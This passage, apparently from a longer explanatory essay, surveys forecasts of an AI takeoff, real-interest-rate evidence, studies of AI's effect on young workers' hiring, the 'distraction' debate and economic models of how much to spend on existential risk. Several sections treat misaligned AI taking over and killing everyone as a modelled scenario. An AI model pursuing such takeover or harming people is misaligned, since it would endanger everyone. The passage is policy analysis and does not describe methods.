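No takeoff has ever happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar problem about AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event came first. "How fast would AI improve once it could do all AI research?" is a conditional question about an event with no precedent, so there is little reason to expect anyone's skill on ordinary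 questions to carry over fully.

### The interest-rate test

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to gauge investors' expectations about AI.

People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers compete for scarcer savings, so interest rates should rise. This makes the test unusually well suited to the all-or-nothing view, because utopia and extinction push rates in the same direction. A standard formula is

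i = ρ + θg + δ

Here i is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, θ equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected 20% growth, the rate would be 21%. If they expected 2% growth but a 10% chance of extinction each year, it would be about 13%.

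Real rates have been nowhere near these levels. Ten-year US government bonds that protect investors against inflation yielded about 2% in 2025. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either expected less growth than before or thought both extinction and a world without scarcity had become less likely.

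This is decent evidence that investors were not expecting an explosion during those years. But the releases came well before AI companies reported any acceleration in their own research, so the results can't show how investors interpreted METR's findings. A small probability of an explosion would also be hard to detect. With the numbers above, a 10% chance of 20% growth next year would add only about 1.5 percentage points to a one-year interest rate. The effect on a ten-year bond would depend on how long investors expected the boom to last.

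The test also assumes that investors have thought about a takeoff and can profit from their views. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. An investor who expects a boom can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years while waiting. The most natural response is to borrow and spend, but banks limit how much people can borrow against income they expect from superintelligence.

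A more serious assumption is that ordinary savers would share in the boom. If people expected AI to make the economy much richer but their own labour worthless, they would want to save more before their wages disappeared, which would push interest rates down. Low rates could therefore mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that many people fear the outcomes between utopia and extinction, in which jobs and ownership matter most. A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, because companies borrowing to build data centres would push rates up even if lenders did not expect a takeoff.

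### Is the probability still low?

If "sudden" refers to calendar time, most close observers of AI progress no longer consider a sudden takeoff improbable. By late November 2026, a well-known sceptic was giving an explosion before 2029 about a one-in-six chance. These observers are a small, self-selected group, many of them read one another's work, and their latest revisions rely heavily on one METR report. Broader groups, such as economists, give lower probabilities for rapid progress, but 14% is not a remote chance. Broad groups have also recently underestimated AI's abilities by wide margins, so their lower estimates offer little reassurance.

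Few of these forecasters predict a sudden break from trend. Lifland and colleagues get most of their dates by extending recent trends, in some cases without assuming any further acceleration. If they are right, what happens in 2027 will astonish most people, though anyone who has followed the data will have roughly expected it.

Opinion is most divided on the economic meaning of "sudden". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, so explosive growth in the near future is still a minority view, and bond markets provided no evidence for it in 2025. But if superintelligence does arrive in 2027 or 2028, it will almost certainly come before any economic boom that could have warned people. This could still count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's economic definition, since factories and robots take time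 to build. Workers would then go through the economic upheaval after superintelligence existed, with very little earlier disruption to prepare them.

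## Disruption without a takeoff, and whether takeoff warnings distract from it

While forecasters argue about a takeoff in 2027, economists can already measure some of the disruption that it is supposed to make moot. Young people in several countries are finding it harder to get office jobs, though it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

### Fewer jobs for young office workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, divided them into five groups, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

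Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and the rest comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, so the gap doesn't mean that AI put 19% of these young workers out of a job. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

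They have some reason to suspect AI. If a slump in certain industries were the whole explanation, older workers in the same occupations should have suffered too, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment also fell in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage records, people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it to help them work. AI may be better at replacing textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge that comes from experience.

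However, differences in education may explain some of the weaker job growth among young workers in the most exposed occupations. At firms with ADP records going back to 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap is 15 points after adjusting for remote work, but 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together leaves a gap of 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

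One interpretation is that something other than AI has hurt graduates' prospects. But language models may threaten graduates' jobs because they have learned much of what colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect economists are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education doesn't fully explain the gap.

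The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study that reported a 16% decline, call the attribution to AI flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that young workers in exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They still describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have estimated the effect of AI. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

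### The same question in other countries

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Some of these young people may have found temporary work instead, so this isn't necessarily a loss of 75,000 jobs.

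Bergeaud and colleagues also found that firms reporting intensive AI use did not have significantly different total employment from other firms. A firm can hire fewer young people without shrinking if fewer of its employees leave, as has happened in France. For example, suppose a firm with 100 employees used to lose and replace ten people a year, and now loses and replaces seven. It still has 100 employees, but it hires three fewer people each year.

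Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in Canadian youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a broader cause, such as a weak economy. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but it finds some hints that people are struggling to find work in the most exposed occupations.

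Those findings are compatible with the American and French ones. AI could make it much harder to become a junior programmer even if a weak economy caused most of the overall decline in young people's job prospects. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes roughly this combination in Sweden. Younger workers are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers is rising, but the overall fall in job adverts is mainly due to a weaker economy.

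A study of Norway is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is responsible. In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares exposed workers with a weighted mix of less exposed ones whose employment had previously followed a similar path. They found a small fall in employment among young exposed workers, which could easily have been chance. When they repeated the analysis as if generative AI had arrived earlier, the estimates for most age groups were larger than with the true date. AI can't have reduced employment before it was available, so at least part of the apparent effect must come from older trends.

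Each of these studies needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without AI. Older workers in the same occupation are a good comparison if other shocks would affect all ages equally, but firms usually cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so an ordinary slowdown also reduces young workers' employment most. Workers in less exposed occupations avoid that problem but differ in other ways, such as education. The Norwegian test is the strictest, though Norway is small and AI may have affected its employers less than American ones. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some American and French occupations, but the true effect could be much smaller than 19%.

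Nobody yet knows the total effect on employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for them. Genre and Parpais report that, in a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mostly in support functions. Firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

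### Why daily life looks much the same

After an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", but that people "still live basically the same lives". Employment has not changed much, productivity growth has been decent but not amazing, and the United States has slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago.

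Smith's observation and the payroll data can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large drop in their employment hardly changes the total. A hiring freeze is also much harder to notice than a layoff. When a firm dismisses 500 people, they know they lost their jobs, but people who would have applied for a job the firm never advertised don't know they missed it.

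People who expected more change have offered different explanations. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions. In that case, much of the disruption may still come as companies and governments adapt. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball nears a perfect sphere. If he is right, even an intelligence explosion might change the world less than its believers expect.

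Smith thinks AI could transform the economy either way, because people can build more data centres and robots whenever they can afford them, but can't quickly produce more workers. He expects each person to end up with many intelligent machines working for them, which he calls "basically another industrial revolution". AI could also help ordinary firms copy the best ones. The German company Zeiss makes exceptionally smooth mirrors using thousands of small tricks that nobody has written down and no single employee knows. Smith imagines AI learning such tricks from sensors and cameras in factories, then suggesting improvements much faster than people could. AI could do this without being far cleverer than people, and it could destroy the advantage of a firm, or a whole town, that had depended on such skills for decades.

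Disruption could therefore become severe without a takeoff. The lack of visible disruption so far is no evidence against a takeoff, since in Cotra's fast takeoff scenario outsiders see little until very late.

A takeoff could still make one effect of the hiring slump moot. Employers who stop training juniors now may run short of experienced staff in the late 2030s, but by then AI might be doing the senior jobs too. A takeoff couldn't restore the pay and experience that young people have already lost.

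### The case that takeoff warnings distract

Many critics fear that talk of AI catastrophe will lead people to neglect the harms AI does now. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. It differs from the all-or-nothing view, which holds that present harms would not matter in a takeoff. The critics think present harms matter a great deal, and worry that powerful people will use speculation about the future as an excuse to ignore them.

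A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, is one of the best-known statements of this view. It argues that stories about an all-powerful AI encourage countries to race for the technology, and that this race helps companies attract investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also objects that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about what to regulate.

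Other critics focus on the motives behind the warnings. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers warnings of extinction a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts the singularity hypothesis, thinks companies use the warnings to look responsible while they avoid dealing with the damage their products already do. Politicians can benefit too, because promising to prevent a future disaster is easier than explaining why they have done so little about privacy or biased software.

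Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It also helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
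2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from addressing present harms. Investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. They think ChatGPT explains this more simply than discussion of existential risk does, since it attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have been in debates about other industries too. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, so warning of extinction would be an odd way to escape regulation.

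Politicians also seem able to work on both kinds of risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became more prominent, and ethics organisations continued to receive funding. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased or abusive material from training data may do a lot to reduce present harms but very little to prevent extinction.

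Swoboda and colleagues show that critics have not proved the distraction hypothesis, but they don't disprove it. Attention to present harms may have grown, but less than it would have without the warnings. The vetoed California bill still took up legislators' time. Swoboda and colleagues also rely mainly on examples from 2023 and 2024, and one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which publicly called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The critics' complaint about who dominates the debate is partly separate from distraction. A few executives could have too much influence over AI policy even if the warnings made no one less worried about jobs and privacy.

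### Testing the hypothesis on individuals

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings change what ordinary people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants:

- 3,000 Americans in the first;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second;
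- 4,800 Americans in the third.

Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause existential risks, present harms and benefits. Later experiments also asked how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

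The warnings did make people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's ability to cause one rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But every group in the third experiment still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally.

The next table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of present harms, which directly tests whether the headlines distract from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they wrote them down in advance. With that many tests, three or four would normally pass the 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so the p-values in the table are corrected for this. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an effect.

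| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Average change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Second | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Their impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | AI's ability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
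| Third | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Their impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction critics feared. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats expected present harms to have a smaller impact, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among Americans. However, the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because it included no Britons, who made up half the participants in the second.

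This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't stop people worrying about present harms. People seem able to hold both worries at once, and in the first experiment a warning about one strengthened the other. But years of news coverage might have a different effect from five headlines. The experiments also tested only warnings of catastrophe in general, and someone convinced that superintelligence would arrive next year might care less about job training than someone who had just read that AI could threaten humanity.

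Even a perfect experiment on attitudes couldn't show how takeoff warnings affect money, laws and research. Participants can rate every risk ten out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between risks. If six test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, only four can check whether hiring software discriminates. Foundations also have to divide their grants, and universities have a limited number of posts. Warnings about a takeoff could shift these resources without changing public opinion, or they could persuade governments to spend more on AI risks of every kind. To find out, researchers would have to follow budgets, bills and appointments over time, and work out what would have happened without the warnings.

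### How specialists divide their concern

Specialists influence many of those decisions, and as a group they don't focus on a single danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 about 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

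When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, no risk got more than 27% of them:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%);
- concentration of power (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%);
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%);
- dangerous AI capabilities (21.6%).

If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have got 12.5% of the choices, and the most popular one got only about twice that. The format partly explains the spread, since an expert who cared only about misaligned AI still had two more choices to make. But if most experts had thought one danger overrode all the others, they would presumably have included it in their three.

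The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe by late 2030. They put it above 10% for five risks, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power, were each at 11%. Misaligned AI was at 9%.

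These figures don't mean that experts consider unemployment as dangerous as an AI takeover. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other criteria. A wave of layoffs could cost that much, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, without killing anyone. Extinction would be far worse but falls into the same category. The experts may also be more worried than most of their colleagues, because many volunteered for the study and they estimated only the risks they specialised in. They answered a year before METR reported that research at Anthropic had accelerated, so some might now rank misaligned AI higher.

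Their reasons for expecting inequality and concentrated power to persist may be more informative than the percentages. They pointed to the enormous amount of computing that advanced AI requires, the advantage of having access to the best models, and how commercial and political power reinforce each other. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside AI models can't fix these problems, which call for competition policy, labour protections and better governance.

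## How to weigh a small chance of an overriding event

Governments and households have to make decisions before anyone knows whether a takeoff will happen. A finance ministry, for example, has to set its budget while forecasters still disagree about 2029. It can work out how much a possible takeoff should change its plans, mostly with simple arithmetic.

### What a possible takeoff does to a jobs policy

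Let p be the chance of a sudden takeoff during the years a jobs policy covers. Let k be the share of the policy's value that survives if the takeoff happens. If the policy would be worth 1 without a takeoff, its expected value is

(1 − p) + pk

Suppose a takeoff would make a retraining programme worthless (k = 0). If the chance of a takeoff, p, is 10%, the programme's expected value is 90% of what it would be without the risk. If p is 60%, it is 40%. But if half the benefits would reach workers before the takeoff (k = 0.5), it is 70% even with p at 60%.

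| Chance of a takeoff (p) | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 0.5 | Value if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.48 |

The policy is close to moot only if p is near 1 and k is near 0. People who argue that a takeoff would make jobs policy pointless usually defend one of these conditions and assume the other.

The value of k can be above 1, as in the last column. A law that gave every citizen a stake in AI companies would be worth more after a takeoff than without one, because people would have lost their wages. k is also an average over different kinds of takeoff. If half of all takeoffs would kill everyone, and in the other half the law would be twice as valuable as without a takeoff, then k is 1 and the chance of a takeoff does not affect the law's expected value.

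A policy can lose most of its expected value and still be worth its cost. Suppose a programme normally brings $3 of benefits for every dollar spent, but none if an explosion happens (k = 0). When p is 60%, its expected benefit is $1.20 per dollar, and it stops being worthwhile only when p passes two-thirds. A weaker programme that normally brings $1.50 stops being worthwhile once p passes one-third. Both programmes are worthwhile under Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Under Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%, the weaker one is not, but the stronger one is unless his figure is above two-thirds.

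### When preparing for a takeoff comes first

The value of preparing for a takeoff rises with its probability, the stakes, and how much preparation would improve the outcome, so preparing can deserve priority even when the probability is small. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeoff and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. The overall risk that a takeoff kills everyone is then 1%. In a country of 340 million people, a programme that cut this risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, would save an expected 340,000 lives. Few other public programmes could save as many, which would be a reason to give them lower priority but would not make them moot.

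In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much avoiding such a risk is worth. American agencies typically value one life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the disaster might happen, this comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

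People might be willing to pay that much for safety, but they shouldn't spend it unless the spending works, so Jones adds assumptions about its effectiveness. In his main case, the 1% risk arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk, and even unlimited spending could remove only half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

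Jones doesn't trust any single set of assumptions, so he also ran the model 10 million times, varying the extinction risk between 0 and 2% and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% (more than $310 billion a year for the United States) in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

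Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for an economic boom. They imagine a planner who cares only about human welfare, discounts future welfare by 3% a year, and must choose between two futures. In one, people keep making the important decisions, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, but if the AI has the wrong goals, everyone dies immediately.

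The answer depends almost entirely on θ, which, as in the interest-rate formula, measures how quickly extra money loses value.

| θ | Highest extinction risk the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

If θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life, so people who already live fairly well would gain little from a boom but lose everything in an extinction. If θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and enough growth can make up for a very large risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behavior put θ above 1. They warn that nobody knows whether a number estimated from people's ordinary financial choices also applies to how humanity should treat its own extinction. This gap is serious because the results in the table range from accepting almost any risk to accepting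 almost none.

They also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. With θ at 1, people would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is because the model measures welfare on a logarithmic scale when θ is 1. With welfare at subsistence set to 0, life during the boom averages about 20.8 units. A 10% chance of losing all of it lowers expected welfare by 2.08 units, the same loss as cutting consumption to an eighth of its level.

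The figure of 87.5% is a poor guide to this year's budget because it assumes that the payment removes the risk completely and that the economy grows by 30% a year, so people would regain their original standard of living about seven years after the cut. Growiec and Prettner find that people should still give up at least 10% of consumption if the risks are much smaller, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. They associate these odds with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about AI doom.

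Their broader conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, is easier to accept than any of these percentages. They cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Jones, using a model in which safety work can fail, also finds that spending should be far higher.

Both models assign a value to avoiding extinction, whether it would follow a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Someone who worries only about fast takeoffs would have to enter a smaller risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives. If it had good reasons to leave people alone, the risk would be lower still.

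### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. People often decide whether to worry about an event by asking whether it will probably happen, and Price thinks this is the wrong test for a disaster.

Some institutions already follow this rule. Emergency-room doctors examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price contrasts these with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000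 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough benchmark. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept.

Price's benchmark of one in 10 million would be nearly impossible to meet as a condition for building AI, because nobody could gather enough evidence to show that the risk of a new technology was so low. It makes more sense as a threshold for attention, since a government can pay twenty people to study a risk without spending several percent of national output on it. A risk that is far too large to ignore can still be too small to justify an enormous programme. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend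 on reducing a 0.1% risk, which is 10,000 times Price's benchmark, is zero if his other main assumptions are unchanged.

Price mainly criticizes the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He thinks anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to examine it. This is compatible with Thorstad's view that the burden of proof falls on people who predict a singularity. Thorstad is asking what people should believe, while Price is asking what they should check, and someone who doubts that a singularity will happen can still think the danger is worth checking.

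### Could this reasoning justify anything?

A common worry about such arguments is that they could justify any sacrifice to avoid a big enough disaster, however improbable the disaster is. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You hardly believe the promise, but the stranger can raise the reward until even a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting it seems worth the wallet.

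Price answers that the objection is reasonable but doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. Jones's model provides a better answer, because it supports safety spending without relying on astronomical stakes. It counts only people who are already alive and values their lives at the figure governments already use for road and pollution rules. When the risk is low enough, the best level of spending in the model is zero. Counting one future generation the same size as today's population would raise the best level from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

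The Pascal's mugging objection is much stronger against arguments that rely on trillions of future people or unlimited wealth. In Growiec and Prettner's table, when θ is 0.7, the promised boom is infinitely valuable, so the planner would accept a 99% chance of killing everyone to get it. The objection applies to that promise too, so anyone who rejects vast stakes as a reason to prevent a takeoff should also reject them as a reason to hurry towards one.

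Critics can also object that nobody can give a reliable probability for something that has never happened. Price replies that engineers and governments usually have to work with rough, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA had no long record of launches in freezing weather when its managers decided to launch.

It often helps to ask which probability would change the decision. The retraining programme that returns $3 per dollar is worthwhile at any p below two-thirds, so a minister doesn't need to know whether p is 10% or 40%. But this works only if the plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. Jones's results vary from zero to more than a fifth of output within the range he considers plausible, and his average of 8.1% depends on the ranges he chose.

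The most difficult objection is that the effort might achieve nothing. In Jones's main case, the benefits of spending are three times the costs, but if spending were only a fifth as effective, none of it would be worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what people would pay can't answer this objection because they assume the payment works.

Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company thinks that slowing down alone would not change the outcome. A binding agreement among all the companies might slow the race. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons. Because the risk is uncertain, it makes sense to increase spending on safety research in stages and see what it achieves. That could resolve some of the uncertainty for a small fraction of Jones's 8%.

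Money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that high-stakes outcomes are worth preparing for, but wants a clearer idea of what they would look like and how likely they are. He also asks people to keep a sense of proportion about other serious risks, "many of which we have not even contemplated yet". Engineered pandemics and nuclear war would meet Price's low bar as well as AI, and the bar can't be used to rank them.

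### Acting on the cases where action matters

Some people who expect a takeoff still plan for a world without one. They reason that if nothing they do now would affect the world after a takeoff, they may as well focus on the world where their choices make a difference.

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on either retraining or wage subsidies. Without a takeoff, retraining would be worth 100 and subsidies 80. With a takeoff, both would be worth nothing. If p is the probability of a takeoff, the expected advantage of retraining is 20 × (1 − p), which is 18 if p is 10% and 0.2 if p is 99%. Retraining has some advantage unless a takeoff is certain, so the government should choose it even if it is nearly sure that a takeoff is coming.

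This argument can also favour work on a takeoff. If p is 10%, a year spent preparing for a takeoff is worth more than a year spent on ordinary problems, provided the preparation would do more than nine times as much good if a takeoff happened. Both uses of the argument require multiplying the benefit by the probability. Someone who has planned for a takeoff for years may forget to do this and start treating a takeoff as certain.

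The argument is less helpful when the government has the option of not spending the money. A takeoff might wipe out the benefits of retraining, but the money would already be spent, and taxpayers could have enjoyed it in the meantime. So the argument can show that retraining is better than subsidies at any p below 1, but not that retraining is worth paying for.

It also fails if choices made now affect the world after a takeoff, as many probably would. Forethought's examples include the norms that developers set for their models and the rules on who may own resources in space. Price quotes a warning from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that decisions people face later "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". Era Dabla-Norris, an IMF economist, made a similar point about economic policy, saying she expected policymakers' decisions to shape the development of AI for decades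 (The National, 2024).

Suppose the government could also spend its money on giving citizens shares in AI companies. This would be worth 60 without a takeoff, and still worth 50 with one because ownership would be hard to change afterwards. It would be a better choice than retraining if p were above 44%. The government could then no longer ignore the takeoff world, because its choice of policy would depend on its estimate of p.

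### A household saving for retirement

A couple in their forties are deciding whether to put $10,000 into a pension. If there is no takeoff, they will need the money. They won't need it if a takeoff kills them or brings abundance that everyone shares. But if machines take over their jobs while property rights survive, the pension could be most of what they have to live on.

If the pension would be worth three times as much to the couple in that last case as it would without a takeoff, and the three kinds of takeoff are equally likely, k is (0 + 0 + 3) ÷ 3, or 1. The couple should then save as if there were no chance of a takeoff. If they think there is only a 10% chance that a takeoff would leave them dependent on their savings, k falls to 0.3. Even if p is 50%, the pension keeps 65% of its value.

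Spending everything would also be a much worse mistake than saving too much, because extra money matters more to people who have little of it. If the couple save and a takeoff then brings abundance, they will have missed some holidays. If they spend everything and no takeoff comes, they could be poor for 25 years.

A serious chance of a takeoff could still reasonably affect what they do. They might take a long trip with their elderly parents sooner. They might also keep more of their savings accessible, since a pension they can't touch until their sixties won't pay the mortgage if they both lose their jobs at 48. Accessible savings would also help in an ordinary recession, so they are a good choice for people who can't estimate p.

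### A government planning for job loss

A government can't wait for certainty either, and it can spread its bets more widely than a household. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI future*, advises policymakers to prepare for several scenarios instead of choosing the one they find most likely. In JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, he describes three and gives each more than a 10% chance:

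- business as usual, where AI raises productivity much as the internet did;
- AGI within 20 years, after gradual progress;
- AGI within three to five years.

Korinek wants governments to test their existing institutions against each scenario. A treasury could ask, for example, what would happen to its income if wages fell by a third in two years. He suggests tax reform, a wider safety net and a small basic income that the government could raise as needed. Most of this would be useful even without AGI. Experts would repeat the exercise regularly and update the probability of each scenario.

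The IMF has since held an exercise of this kind with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which Korinek launched at the University of Virginia. The resulting IMF note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, calls for treating AI as a transition that matters to the whole economy rather than as a standard technology shock.

Some measures would be useful at almost any p:

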